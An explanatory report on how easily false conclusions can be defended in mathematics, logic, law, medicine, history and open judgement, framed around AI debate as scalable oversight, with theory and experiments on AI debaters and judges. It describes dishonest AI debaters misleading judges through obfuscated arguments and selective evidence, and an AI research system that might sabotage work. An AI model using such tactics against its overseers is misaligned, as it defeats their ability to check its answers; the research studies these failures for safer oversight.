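# How easily false conclusions can be convincingly defended in mathematics, logic, law, medicine, history and open-ended judgement

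## The question and how it is measured

An advocate can argue for a false conclusion in any subject, but the chance of convincing people varies widely by subject. Psychologists, legal scholars, medical researchers and historians have long studied how people come to accept false claims in their own fields. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have asked the question more generally, because some proposals for supervising capable AI systems rely on argument to reveal which answer is true. This report compares a wide range of domains: mathematics, formal logic, law, medicine, history, and open-ended judgement, which includes questions of ethics, policy and taste.

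An advocate who wants a listener to keep believing that 17 × 24 = 418 (the product is 408) has to show working that contains an error, such as 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 78, total 418. If the listener questions 17 × 4, the advocate must maintain that 34 + 34 = 78, which anyone who can add will see is wrong. Longer explanations make the claim harder to defend because each one moves the error into a smaller sum, so the advocate can realistically succeed only with a listener who does not check.

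The claim that educated Europeans in the Middle Ages thought the Earth was flat is false, but an advocate can defend it for a long time without saying anything untrue. Lactantius, a Christian writer of the early fourth century, ridiculed the idea of a round Earth. Cosmas Indicopleustes, a sixth-century merchant, wrote a whole book against it. Many medieval maps show the inhabited world as a disc. The advocate must leave out Bede, who described the Earth as a globe in the eighth century, and Sacrobosco's *On the Sphere*, a standard university textbook from the thirteenth century onwards. If the listener hears of them anyway, the advocate can call them exceptions. The argument is then about how typical each writer was, which no single document can settle.

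A checkable step is a part of an argument that the listener can confirm or refute without trusting the advocate, such as the line 17 × 4 = 78. The case for a flat Earth depends on selective evidence, which is a set of true statements chosen and framed, with others left out, so that together they support a false conclusion.

### Debate and the claim behind it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using contests of this kind to train AI. In a debate, two advocates argue for competing answers before a judge, a person or AI model that knows less than they do and decides which answer to accept. In the 2018 version, two AI systems each state an answer, take turns making short statements up to a limit, and are rewarded only for winning the verdict. Argument-based oversight is the general name for supervising an AI system by having AI systems argue about its answers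 in front of a judge.

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with results from complexity theory, but wrote that whether the claim is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. They give one example where it seems to hold and one where it fails. In the first, two debaters dispute a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. One says that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729, the other defends the lemma, and the dispute narrows until the judge only has to check one small inference. In the second, both debaters know how a coin landed but the judge never gets to see it, so nothing either debater says can help the judge decide who is right.

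History is an awkward case between the long proof and the hidden coin. Under the 2018 rules, an advocate can win by refuting just one point in the opponent's case. This suits a chain of deductions, where the conclusion depends on every step, but is less suited to an argument built from many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues recognised this and suggested that debaters might then have to state how confident they were in each piece. The flat-Earth case is an argument of this kind, because an opponent who explains away the maps must still answer the evidence from Lactantius and Cosmas.

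*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, the method that experiments usually compare with debate. A single consultant argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of the common practice of training AI models on human ratings, where a model can get a good rating just by sounding right.

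To score these verdicts, an experimenter needs ground truth, meaning the answer that counts as correct, established independently of the debate. Irving and Askell (2019) pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people would most want debate for questions with no other source of truth, where nobody can tell whether the debate reached the right answer. They proposed starting with questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. They also asked that the false answer be plausible, since otherwise the honest side wins for uninteresting reasons.

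### Truth advantage and judge accuracy

Truth advantage is the rate at which judges accept the true side when an advocate argues for it, minus the rate at which they accept the false side when an equally able advocate argues for that. Suppose a consultant argues for the true answer in 100 consultancy sessions, and judges accept it in 80. In another 100 sessions the consultant argues for the false answer, and judges accept it in 45. The truth advantage is 80% − 45% = 35 percentage points. Zero means that judges accept the consultant's answer equally often whether it is true or false, and a negative value means that they accept it more often when it is false.

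Most experiments instead report judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match ground truth. In the invented case, the judges were right 80 times when the consultant told the truth and 55 times when the consultant did not, for an overall accuracy of 67.5%. When the sides are split evenly, truth advantage is twice the accuracy minus one, here 2 × 0.675 − 1 = 0.35, so either can be calculated from the other. The same formula holds for a debate between a true and a false answer, because accepting one side means rejecting the other.

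The two measures diverge once consultants choose their own side. If they argue for the true answer in 90% of sessions and the judges behave exactly as before, accuracy rises to 77.5%, although the judges are no better at resisting a falsehood. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) considers an imaginary judge who believes whatever the AI says. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, was allowed to pick a side on school mathematics problems, it picked the correct one more than 90% of the time. The imaginary judge would therefore have been more than 90% accurate, with a truth advantage of zero.

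Their own measure, the agent score difference, is close to truth advantage on a logarithmic scale. If a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing a truthful advocate, and gives the false answer 0.6 after hearing a lying one, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The logarithm puts more weight on gaps between low probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.69, although they differ by only 0.1.

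Neither accuracy nor truth advantage shows how much of the verdict the argument produced. A judge who already knows that 17 × 24 is 408 can ignore both advocates and be right every time. Michael and colleagues dealt with this by asking about science-fiction stories that their judges had not read, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening probability lay between 45% and 55%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer before the debate and again afterwards. Their figures show how badly a final score can mislead. The model Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, finished at 79% accuracy and the human judges at 57.6%. But the model had started at 85%, and the people, about half of whom began by design with a false belief about the topic, at 41.3%. (The model's fall could be chance, at p = .068.)

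The advocates may also differ in skill. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) examined human judges' wrong verdicts. They traced most of those in debates to a poor performance by the debater with the correct answer, who had usually quoted the wrong passages. Such errors, which a better advocate would have avoided, lower the measured truth advantage.

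The distortion can also go the other way, making truth look easier to defend than it is. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four AI models debate 145 moral and opinion questions, and found the models more persuasive when they defended the position they already held. If this carries over to factual questions, a model that knows the true answer will argue for the false one less persuasively than if it believed it. Having each model argue both sides, as Carro and colleagues did, controls for differences in general ability but not for this handicap. It is unclear what the handicap consists of, since a separate AI rater preferred the arguments the models made against their own beliefs.

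### Four properties of a domain

At least four properties affect how long a falsehood can survive argument. The first, which matters most directly, is whether the judge can check the steps, as the sum and the hidden coin show. The second is whether the evidence is complete and available to both parties. If the advocate has seen things that the judge has not, this information gap leaves room for selective evidence. (A judge who has seen everything may still be less skilled than the advocate, which is a capability gap.) The third is whether an agreed answer exists, because without one an advocate can always say that reasonable people differ. The fourth is how soon errors come to light. When they are found quickly, misleading advocates lose credibility and judges learn what a misleading argument looks like.

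In mathematics, all the evidence is on the page, a reader can in principle check every step of a proof, and mathematicians nearly always end up agreeing on whether it works. An error in a long proof can still go unnoticed for years if few people read it closely. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check each step by machine, remove that delay once someone has written the proof in the software's formal language. Errors are easiest to detect in formal logic, where the premises are all the evidence and fixed rules determine whether the conclusion follows. A listener who applies the rules correctly finds the error at once, but one who doesn't may judge the argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

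A court can check the wording of a statute or the date on a letter, but it cannot directly check what a witness saw, and each party presents the evidence that helps its own case. The verdict is the official answer, but it may be wrong, and the error can take decades to come to light, if it ever does. In medicine, readers can check a claim against published trials, though weighing statistical evidence takes training and the evidence is often incomplete. Doctors usually agree on an answer at any given time, but later trials may overturn it. In a single patient, the effects of a wrong treatment may appear within hours, or they may look just like the normal course of the illness.

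Historians can check a quotation against the document, but they have more trouble checking an inference from documents to a motive or a cause, and the surviving record is incomplete for everyone. They agree on many events but on fewer explanations, and a mistake can stand until someone finds a new source or rereads an old one. Open-ended judgement has few checkable steps, and often has no agreed answer and no point when an error would show. Without ground truth, researchers can't compute a truth advantage and can measure only which side persuades, as Carro and colleagues did with their moral questions.

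These descriptions fit typical questions in each domain, but many questions are not typical. For example, history includes questions such as the date of a treaty, which anyone can look up.

### Why the domains are hard to compare

Ranking the six domains properly would require the same judges throughout, equally hard questions and equally tempting false answers. Existing research mostly lacks all of these. Within AI debate research, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) does not try to reconcile its results fully with earlier ones, because the procedures, tasks and judges differed too much. In its baseline, the consultant argued for the answer it had reached itself, so a gain over consultancy does not mean the same thing as in experiments that assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Research on how easily AI models are persuaded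 is also divided, typically dealing with either factual questions or open moral and policy questions, according to the review of earlier work in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026).

Differences in question difficulty alone can produce a large gap in judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) divided the questions in a single dataset by whether a model, given the choice, picked the correct side to defend. Judges of debates were right on 82.5% of the easy questions and 65.7% of the hard ones. A gap of that size between law and medicine, for example, might only mean that the questions in one field were harder.

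No published study appears to test all six domains with the same procedure. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. They gave AI models multiple-choice exam questions and then tried to change their answers over three turns. They argued for the correct answer where the model had been wrong and for a plausible false one where it had been right. Five of their subjects roughly match domains compared here, with philosophy as a partial stand-in for open-ended judgement.

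| Subject | Wrong answers corrected after true appeals | Right answers abandoned after false appeals | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88% | 69% | 19 |
| Health | 74% | 63% | 11 |
| History | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Philosophy | 76% | 72% | 4 |
| Law | 73% | 72% | 1 |

The last column resembles a truth advantage, but the order of the subjects may not show that checkable steps matter. Each model heard true appeals only on questions it had first answered wrongly, so the true and false appeals concerned different questions. The models began with 23% of answers right in mathematics, against 49% in health, and a wrong guess may be easy to change. On the false appeals alone, history looks the safest of the five subjects and mathematics no better than middling. It is also unclear how much the arguments themselves mattered. Across the seven open-weight models (those with downloadable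 parameters), Tan and colleagues found that repeating the false answer was as effective as any of the arguments for it.

How often a false claim is accepted can depend more on the judge than on the subject. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) added a false claim from a supposed expert to 1,302 exam questions in 13 subjects, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy but not history or formal logic. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, adopted the false answer on 93% of questions in professional law and 43% in elementary mathematics. GPT-5, its 2025 successor, did so on 8% and 0%. The order of subjects also changed between the two models. GPT-4 adopted the false answer more often in college mathematics than in professional medicine (89% against 76%), while GPT-5 did so slightly less often (2% against 4%), a difference of about two questions.

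## What theory predicts about checking arguments

Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. Alice says the total is 52,400, when it is really 52,300. She must give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the subtotals must add up to her total. Because her total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong. Say she gives 26,100 for the first 512 numbers, which really come to 26,000, and the correct 26,300 for the rest. Bob picks the first half, Alice gives subtotals for two groups of 256 within it, and so on. Each round halves the list in dispute, so after ten rounds they disagree about a single number. Alice says it is 147, the judge looks it up and finds 47, and Bob wins.

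If Alice's total had been right, she could have given correct subtotals in every round, and Bob would have lost at the last step. Either way, the judge does ten additions and looks up one number. A list of a million numbers would take only twenty rounds. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below a very large limit. The judge does simple arithmetic in each round and, at the end, checks whether a single number is prime.

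### From halving to PSPACE

The halving trick matters most for computations that are far too long for the judge to carry out. Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as the question gets longer. A method takes polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The theory of debate treats the judge as a polynomial-time method and the debaters as unbounded, meaning that they can carry out any computation, however long.

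A polynomial-time judge working alone can solve the problems in the class P. If one advocate can give the judge a solution to check, the judge can confirm the answer to any problem in NP, such as whether a very large sudoku has a solution. Filling in the grid may be hard, but checking a full grid is easy. If two opposed debaters take turns for a polynomial number of rounds, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes.

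The reason is much the same as with the sum. A computer with *s* bits of memory has 2^*s* possible states, and if it returned to an earlier state it would repeat the same steps forever. A computation that finishes therefore takes at most about 2^*s* steps. Alice states what the memory holds at the end and what it held halfway through. If the end is wrong, one of the two halves contains a mistake. Bob says which, and they repeat the process on that half. After about *s* rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. With 100 bits of memory the computation could take 10^30 steps, but the debate takes about 100 rounds.

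Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge can get the right answer from a perfectly played debate. Perfect play in Go is such a problem if the number of moves is limited. They offered the result as an analogy because they did not expect to be able to train an AI system that could solve every problem in PSPACE.

The judge does not even have to read most of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. Their main theorem is that the problems debate can efficiently decide are exactly those for which this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length. (Formally the class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows a fixed body of advice for each length of question.)

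In the proof, Alice writes out every step of the judge's computation and Bob names one step that does not follow. If the computation consists of *m* simple logical operations, the judge reads log₂ *m* bits to learn which step Bob named and three more to check it, or about 23 bits in total for a million operations. The theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters, and it counts only the bits the judge reads, so the transcript may be far longer.

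### Errors that nobody can locate

Bob could tell which half of the list was wrong because he could add up each half himself. A debater with limited computing power may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which part of the argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this had happened in their experiments. They used the term "obfuscated argument" for a long argument known to contain an error that neither side can feasibly locate.

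They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes so that it would be hard to factor. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater can run a quick test which shows that it does, without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none, arguing that there is no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could factor RSA-2048 by asking the same question about smaller and smaller ranges. Even if the debaters divide the range into a great many pieces, at most two contain a factor, so a piece that the judge picks at random will almost certainly contain none, as the dishonest debater claimed.

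The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint and say that the proof behind the quick test must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it is flawed but cannot say where. Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is far easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is some evidence that it is correct.

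Their physics debates were harder to fix. People debated problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, which ensured that the problems would be difficult for them. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. Nobody could see at the early branches which side contained the mistake, and finding it seemed to require checking every step.

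The honest arguments looked much the same. Two already had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and an error in any one of many steps could have invalidated the whole argument. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. This evidence is informal, and they had not systematically tried the false arguments on other experts, who might have found the flaws. The tactic also mattered less in free conversation, where a dishonest debater could already be vague or change the subject.

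Experts are vulnerable to this problem because they often know things in ways they cannot explain to a beginner. A physicist may see from the conservation of energy that an answer is wrong, but that is little help in finding the bad step in an argument that never mentions energy and deals with thirty separate forces. The physicist may also suspect the argument because of long experience with similar problems, but can hardly prove to the judge that it is flawed.

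When debaters are limited to polynomial time, the guarantee covers only problems in MA, rather than all of PSPACE. MA is roughly NP with a judge who may also use randomness in checking. In practice, this limits the guarantee to conclusions whose whole argument the debaters could have written out for the judge to check.

### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can settle. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's mistake,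 and she gains more when the mistake is larger.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while maintaining that one of the ten is certainly false, so the whole claim fails. To exploit his estimates, Alice would have to identify the false subclaim, for which 90% is badly wrong, but she cannot. For the other nine, Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she then divides the subclaim she picks in the same way, his error shrinks to about one percentage point.

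Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always defend himself in this way, on average over many questions, with computing power comparable to Alice's. "Comparable" here allows for a large factor that includes 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This term is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

The new rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win, since Bob can also cast a little doubt on every part of a true argument. The theorem guarantees that she wins only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Reversing the majority would require a quarter of the favourable studies, a sixth of the total, to be wrong. The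 probability that the conclusion is wrong is therefore at most 4ε, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs every one of 100 steps, ρ is 100.

The protocol rejects a true argument if it is unstable, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small in empirical science and in legal arguments, because both combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. The drug example supports this for large reviews of trials. It holds less clearly for legal arguments, since a prosecutor usually has to prove every element of an offence, and one element may rest on a single witness. An earlier preprint of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three of the authors found and corrected the mistake.

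Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, used simpler rules to obtain a stronger guarantee, that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on each individual question and not only on average. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for further debate. Suppose Alice falsely claims that most papers on a question support her. If she counts two-thirds of the papers as support, at least a quarter of those she counts must be wrong or misdescribed, so each random pick has at least a one in four chance of exposing her. If she counts 50 out of 99, a single bad paper would overturn the majority and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive.

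This can greatly reduce the amount of checking needed. An argument three levels deep, with 99 subclaims under each claim and a two-thirds majority at every level, has 970,299 claims at the bottom. Checking one random path down catches a false conclusion at least one time in 64 (4 × 4 × 4), so checking 300 paths will catch it with 99% probability. If every subclaim has to be true, as in a proof, the chance per path falls to one in 970,299, and Bob might as well check everything. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do fundamentally better if the debate uses human judgements without any knowledge of how people reach them. For long chains of deduction, these protocols therefore offer little beyond reading the whole argument, unless the critic can see where the error is or someone can find a more stable argument for the same conclusion.

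### True evidence for a false conclusion

A drug may do nothing even though two-thirds of the published studies find it effective, if its makers published only the favourable trials. If Alice cites the two-thirds figure to argue that the drug works, her argument contains no false step for Bob to find.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed how much a persuader can achieve without lying, even before a fully rational judge. In its example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, guilty or not. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so he convicts when guilt is at least 50% probable. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone if he had no evidence, and would convict 30% if he had perfect evidence.

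The prosecutor can do better than either by choosing what to investigate. Of 100 defendants, the best inquiry incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. It might establish, for instance, whether the defendant was in the neighbourhood that night. The judge knows exactly how the inquiry works, and correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant is guilty with probability 30/60, which is just enough to convict. So the judge convicts 60 defendants, half of them innocent.

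No inquiry could produce more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the convicted defendants must be guilty and only 30 defendants are. If the judge required 90% certainty, the maximum would be 33. The example also shows a weakness in truth advantage as a measure. The judge convicts 100% of the guilty and 43% of the innocent, a truth advantage of 57 points, but reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone without a hearing.

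An outsider also cannot infer much from the conviction rate. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a newcomer who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If zealous prosecutors won all those convictions in the way just described, only 20% of all defendants were guilty.

### What an opponent can add

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has to report the result of the inquiry, whatever it is, but real advocates can often keep quiet about a bad result. A careful judge can respond by assuming that a document the prosecutor failed to produce would have helped the defence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts examined when this is enough and when the judge needs competing parties. They assumed that evidence is verifiable, so a party can withhold it but cannot forge it. Competition may be unnecessary if the judge reasons well about the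 parties' motives and knows what evidence to expect, but it is not generally enough by itself if the judge is naive or poorly informed.

It does suffice if at least one party also wants the truth known, whatever the truth is. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise this condition in later work on competing persuaders. A criminal trial seems to meet it, because the defence wants the judge to know that an innocent client is innocent. In the example above, a defence lawyer who could prove where the 30 wrongly incriminated people had been would reduce convictions from 60 to 30. But the lawyer needs evidence, and a person who spent the evening at home alone may have none.

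Evidence also costs money to find and present. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosure is costly, each party may reveal less because it expects the other to reveal more, so adding a party can leave the judge worse off. When concealing or falsifying evidence is costly instead, each party may reveal more because it expects the other to do so.

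Both sides may also have true evidence, and more of it than the judge has time to hear. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite aims each present four historical cases. Of the 40 increases on record, 32 support one side and 8 the other. Both economists can easily find four, so the politician can't tell from their cases which side has more support.

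The politician can still learn which economist has more cases to choose from, for example by publishing a random ranking of every possible set of four cases and letting the economist who presents the higher-ranked set win. There are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32 but only 70 ways to choose four from 8, so the economist with fewer cases wins about one time in 500. This works because the right answer in the example is whichever side has more cases. In real disputes, the side with more evidence may not be right. In history, the number of surviving documents may depend on who kept an archive, and an economist might object that one large, well-studied wage increase is better evidence than ten obscure ones.

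Kovařík and Carey give a more general account of what happens when the number of rounds is limited in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). In their model, the world consists of separate facts, and each debater reveals one fact per round. Debaters cannot lie, because the judge could check what they reveal. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it. If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, debate leads to the true answer, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. If there is even one more relevant fact than there are rounds, the error can be as large as possible.

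Some questions put the honest debater at a disadvantage. If a claim is true only when ten conditions hold, the honest debater has to show all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. On other questions, each new fact can reverse the judge's opinion, so whoever speaks last wins. A dishonest debater can also waste time by raising a problem that sounds serious and takes several rounds to rebut.

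Debate does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, because their effects on the judge's odds then multiply, and each debater does best by presenting the strongest pieces first. The verdict can still change with the length of the debate. Suppose the judge starts with even odds, the true side has twenty pieces of evidence that each double the odds in its favour, and the false side has three that each multiply the odds by eight. After three rounds of one piece each, the judge favours the false answer by 64 to 1. The false side has then used all its evidence, so the odds are even again after nine rounds and 2,048 to 1 for the truth after all twenty.

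Kovařík and Carey also suggest a way to test a debate without knowing the correct answer. If the result depends heavily on the order in which the debaters speak, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

### What a safety case has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company trains the system through debate so that honest answers earn the most reward. Some of the safety case's assumptions are about training, such as that the system does not deliberately avoid strategies that training would reward. Others are about judges and questions, and these matter for argument in any field.

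Judges can make some mistakes, as long as their systematic errors stay within some limit. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out during training, but not mistakes that come from shared biases or emotional appeals. In their scenario an AI model imitates the human judges, so that model has to be accurate as well. Researchers could measure human errors in areas like mathematics, where they know the answers, but the results might not apply to questions that nobody can check.

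How much a few wrong verdicts matter is unsettled. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn the judge's standards from the verdicts. It constructs cases in which the debaters would give at most *d* wrong answers with a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts force a number of wrong answers proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the rate of mistakes can eventually fall to about the rate of wrong labels. These debate results are for the worst case, with the wrong verdicts placed where they do the most harm, so they do not refute the claim about random mistakes. But they suggest that a low error rate among judges gives little assurance of right answers if the errors fall in such places. The paper also describes cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers but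 cooperating ones do after a few mistakes.

The questions must have stable arguments, or the system will be safe but often unable to answer. It must also be possible to defend the true answer in explicit steps. Buhl and colleagues doubt that this always holds even in AI research, where a good researcher's sense of which project will work may come from having seen many others. They worry more about false answers that hold up step by step. An advocate might use the same word in different senses in two subclaims, each true in the sense used there. A judge who sees only the last subclaim in dispute would miss the switch. Debaters can expose it if the rules let them question each other about earlier statements, but prover-estimator debate has no such rule. Buhl and colleagues leave questions that involve value judgements out of their sketch, and they do not consider its argument strong with current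 techniques.

### Predictions for the six domains

Most arguments in formal logic are short, so a group should reject a false conclusion as soon as one member points out the bad step, even if no one else had noticed it. Errors should persist mainly among people who reason alone.

Short mathematical proofs should behave the same way. With long proofs, mathematicians should sometimes know that a result is wrong, for instance from a counterexample, well before they find the faulty step. Errors should last longest in long proofs with few readers. Proof assistants should catch these errors without anyone telling them where to look, but not mistakes in translating the theorem into the formal language.

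In law, an opponent should help most when both sides can get the same evidence and the court can verify it. More wrong verdicts should come from evidence that one side withheld or testimony that nobody could check than from faulty legal reasoning. A higher standard of proof should also make it harder for a prosecutor to win a conviction by presenting evidence selectively, though it would also lead courts to acquit some guilty people.

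Medical conclusions that rest on many independent trials should survive the discovery that a few were flawed. False conclusions should last longest where unfavourable trials went unpublished, where all the trials share a defect, or where there is only one small study. A patient with a single adviser, like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, relies on evidence that someone else chose, but the patient usually knows less about how it was chosen. Such a patient should therefore be easier to mislead than the readers of a medical journal.

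A false historical account supported by a few striking documents should be persuasive in a short exchange but unpersuasive once critics have had years in the archives. In history, the true side should therefore have a smaller advantage in short debates than in long ones, provided that both sides can consult the sources. If the documents that would refute the false account are lost, people may believe it indefinitely.

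The theorems guarantee nothing about open-ended questions with no agreed answer. Verdicts on these questions will probably depend on the advocates' skill, the judge's earlier opinions and the order of speaking, and changing that order will probably alter more verdicts than it does in mathematics. Many policy questions also contain factual ones, such as what happened to productivity after past increases in the minimum wage. A false answer to a factual question like this should be about as hard to defend as a false claim in medicine or history.

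## Debates judged by people

After Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, the next experiments with human judges used reading comprehension questions, which are easy to obtain. The debaters read a story that the judge did not, and the correct answer could be checked against the story.

### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Parrish and colleagues published two such experiments in 2022. They took hard questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and showed judges an argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. In the second experiment, each side also got a turn to reply. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate in either experiment.

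Michael and colleagues used the same collection a year later and had more success. Their debates ran for as many rounds as the judge wanted. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story, and highlighting showed the judge which words were actually in the story. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, so a debater could quote less than 1% of an average story per turn.

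A verified quotation is a checkable step. Suppose the question is whether a captain meant to abandon his crew, and the dishonest debater quotes him: "We leave without them." The judge knows that the line is real but doesn't know its context. The honest debater, who has the whole story, can quote the next line, "Unless they signal by dawn." Without verification, the judge couldn't decide, as in the case of the hidden coin, because either debater could have made the line up. When quotations are verified, debaters can withhold evidence but not forge it, as Milgrom and Roberts assumed. Each debater also has all the evidence that the other might withhold.

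Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges in a study by Michael and colleagues. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04), which are truth advantages of about 68 and 48 points. Because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer, the researchers put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. Debates were also shorter and revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average against 5.8% in consultancies.

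Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The most common failing in debates that ended in a wrong verdict was that the honest debater had not used important evidence, which happened in 46% of them. In 25%, possibly including some of the same debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. Consultancies and debates each produced only about 25 wrong verdicts, so each of these failings occurred in at most about 13 cases.

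Consultancies worked less well than the judges' accuracy suggests. Judges gave a probability for each answer, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right one, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, and the penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.2 of the consultancy figure. So although judges in consultancies were right three times in four, they scored no better than if they had stayed at 50%, because they were too confident when they were wrong.

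When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage of debate disappeared, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. It also debated poorly, since 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

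### More persuasive debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports a larger effect with AI debaters on the same kind of story. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write sixteen versions of each argument, and a second model, which had not read the story, picked the most persuasive. Software checked every quotation against the text and labelled it verified or unverified, and Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations. Thirty people trained as judges, and 21 remained after a test of how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts.

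These judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The consultancy figure is close to the 80% that Michael and colleagues found with GPT-4, while the debate figure is ten points higher than theirs. Better arguments from the AI may explain the higher debate figure, but the judges and the rules differed too.

Khan and colleagues also examined what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They made 20 debaters from four AI models, with different amounts of selection and rewriting, and rated them in a tournament on the Elo scale used in chess. A debater rated *E*₁ should beat one rated *E*₂ with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)). Each debater received one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the incorrect one. If the first rating is 100 points higher, the correct side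 should win 64% of debates between two copies of the same debater. If it is 200 points higher, the correct side should win 76%.

As debaters became more persuasive overall, those arguing for the right answer gained more than those arguing for the wrong one, and judges became more accurate. With single consultants, greater persuasiveness helped those arguing for the wrong answer more, and accuracy fell.

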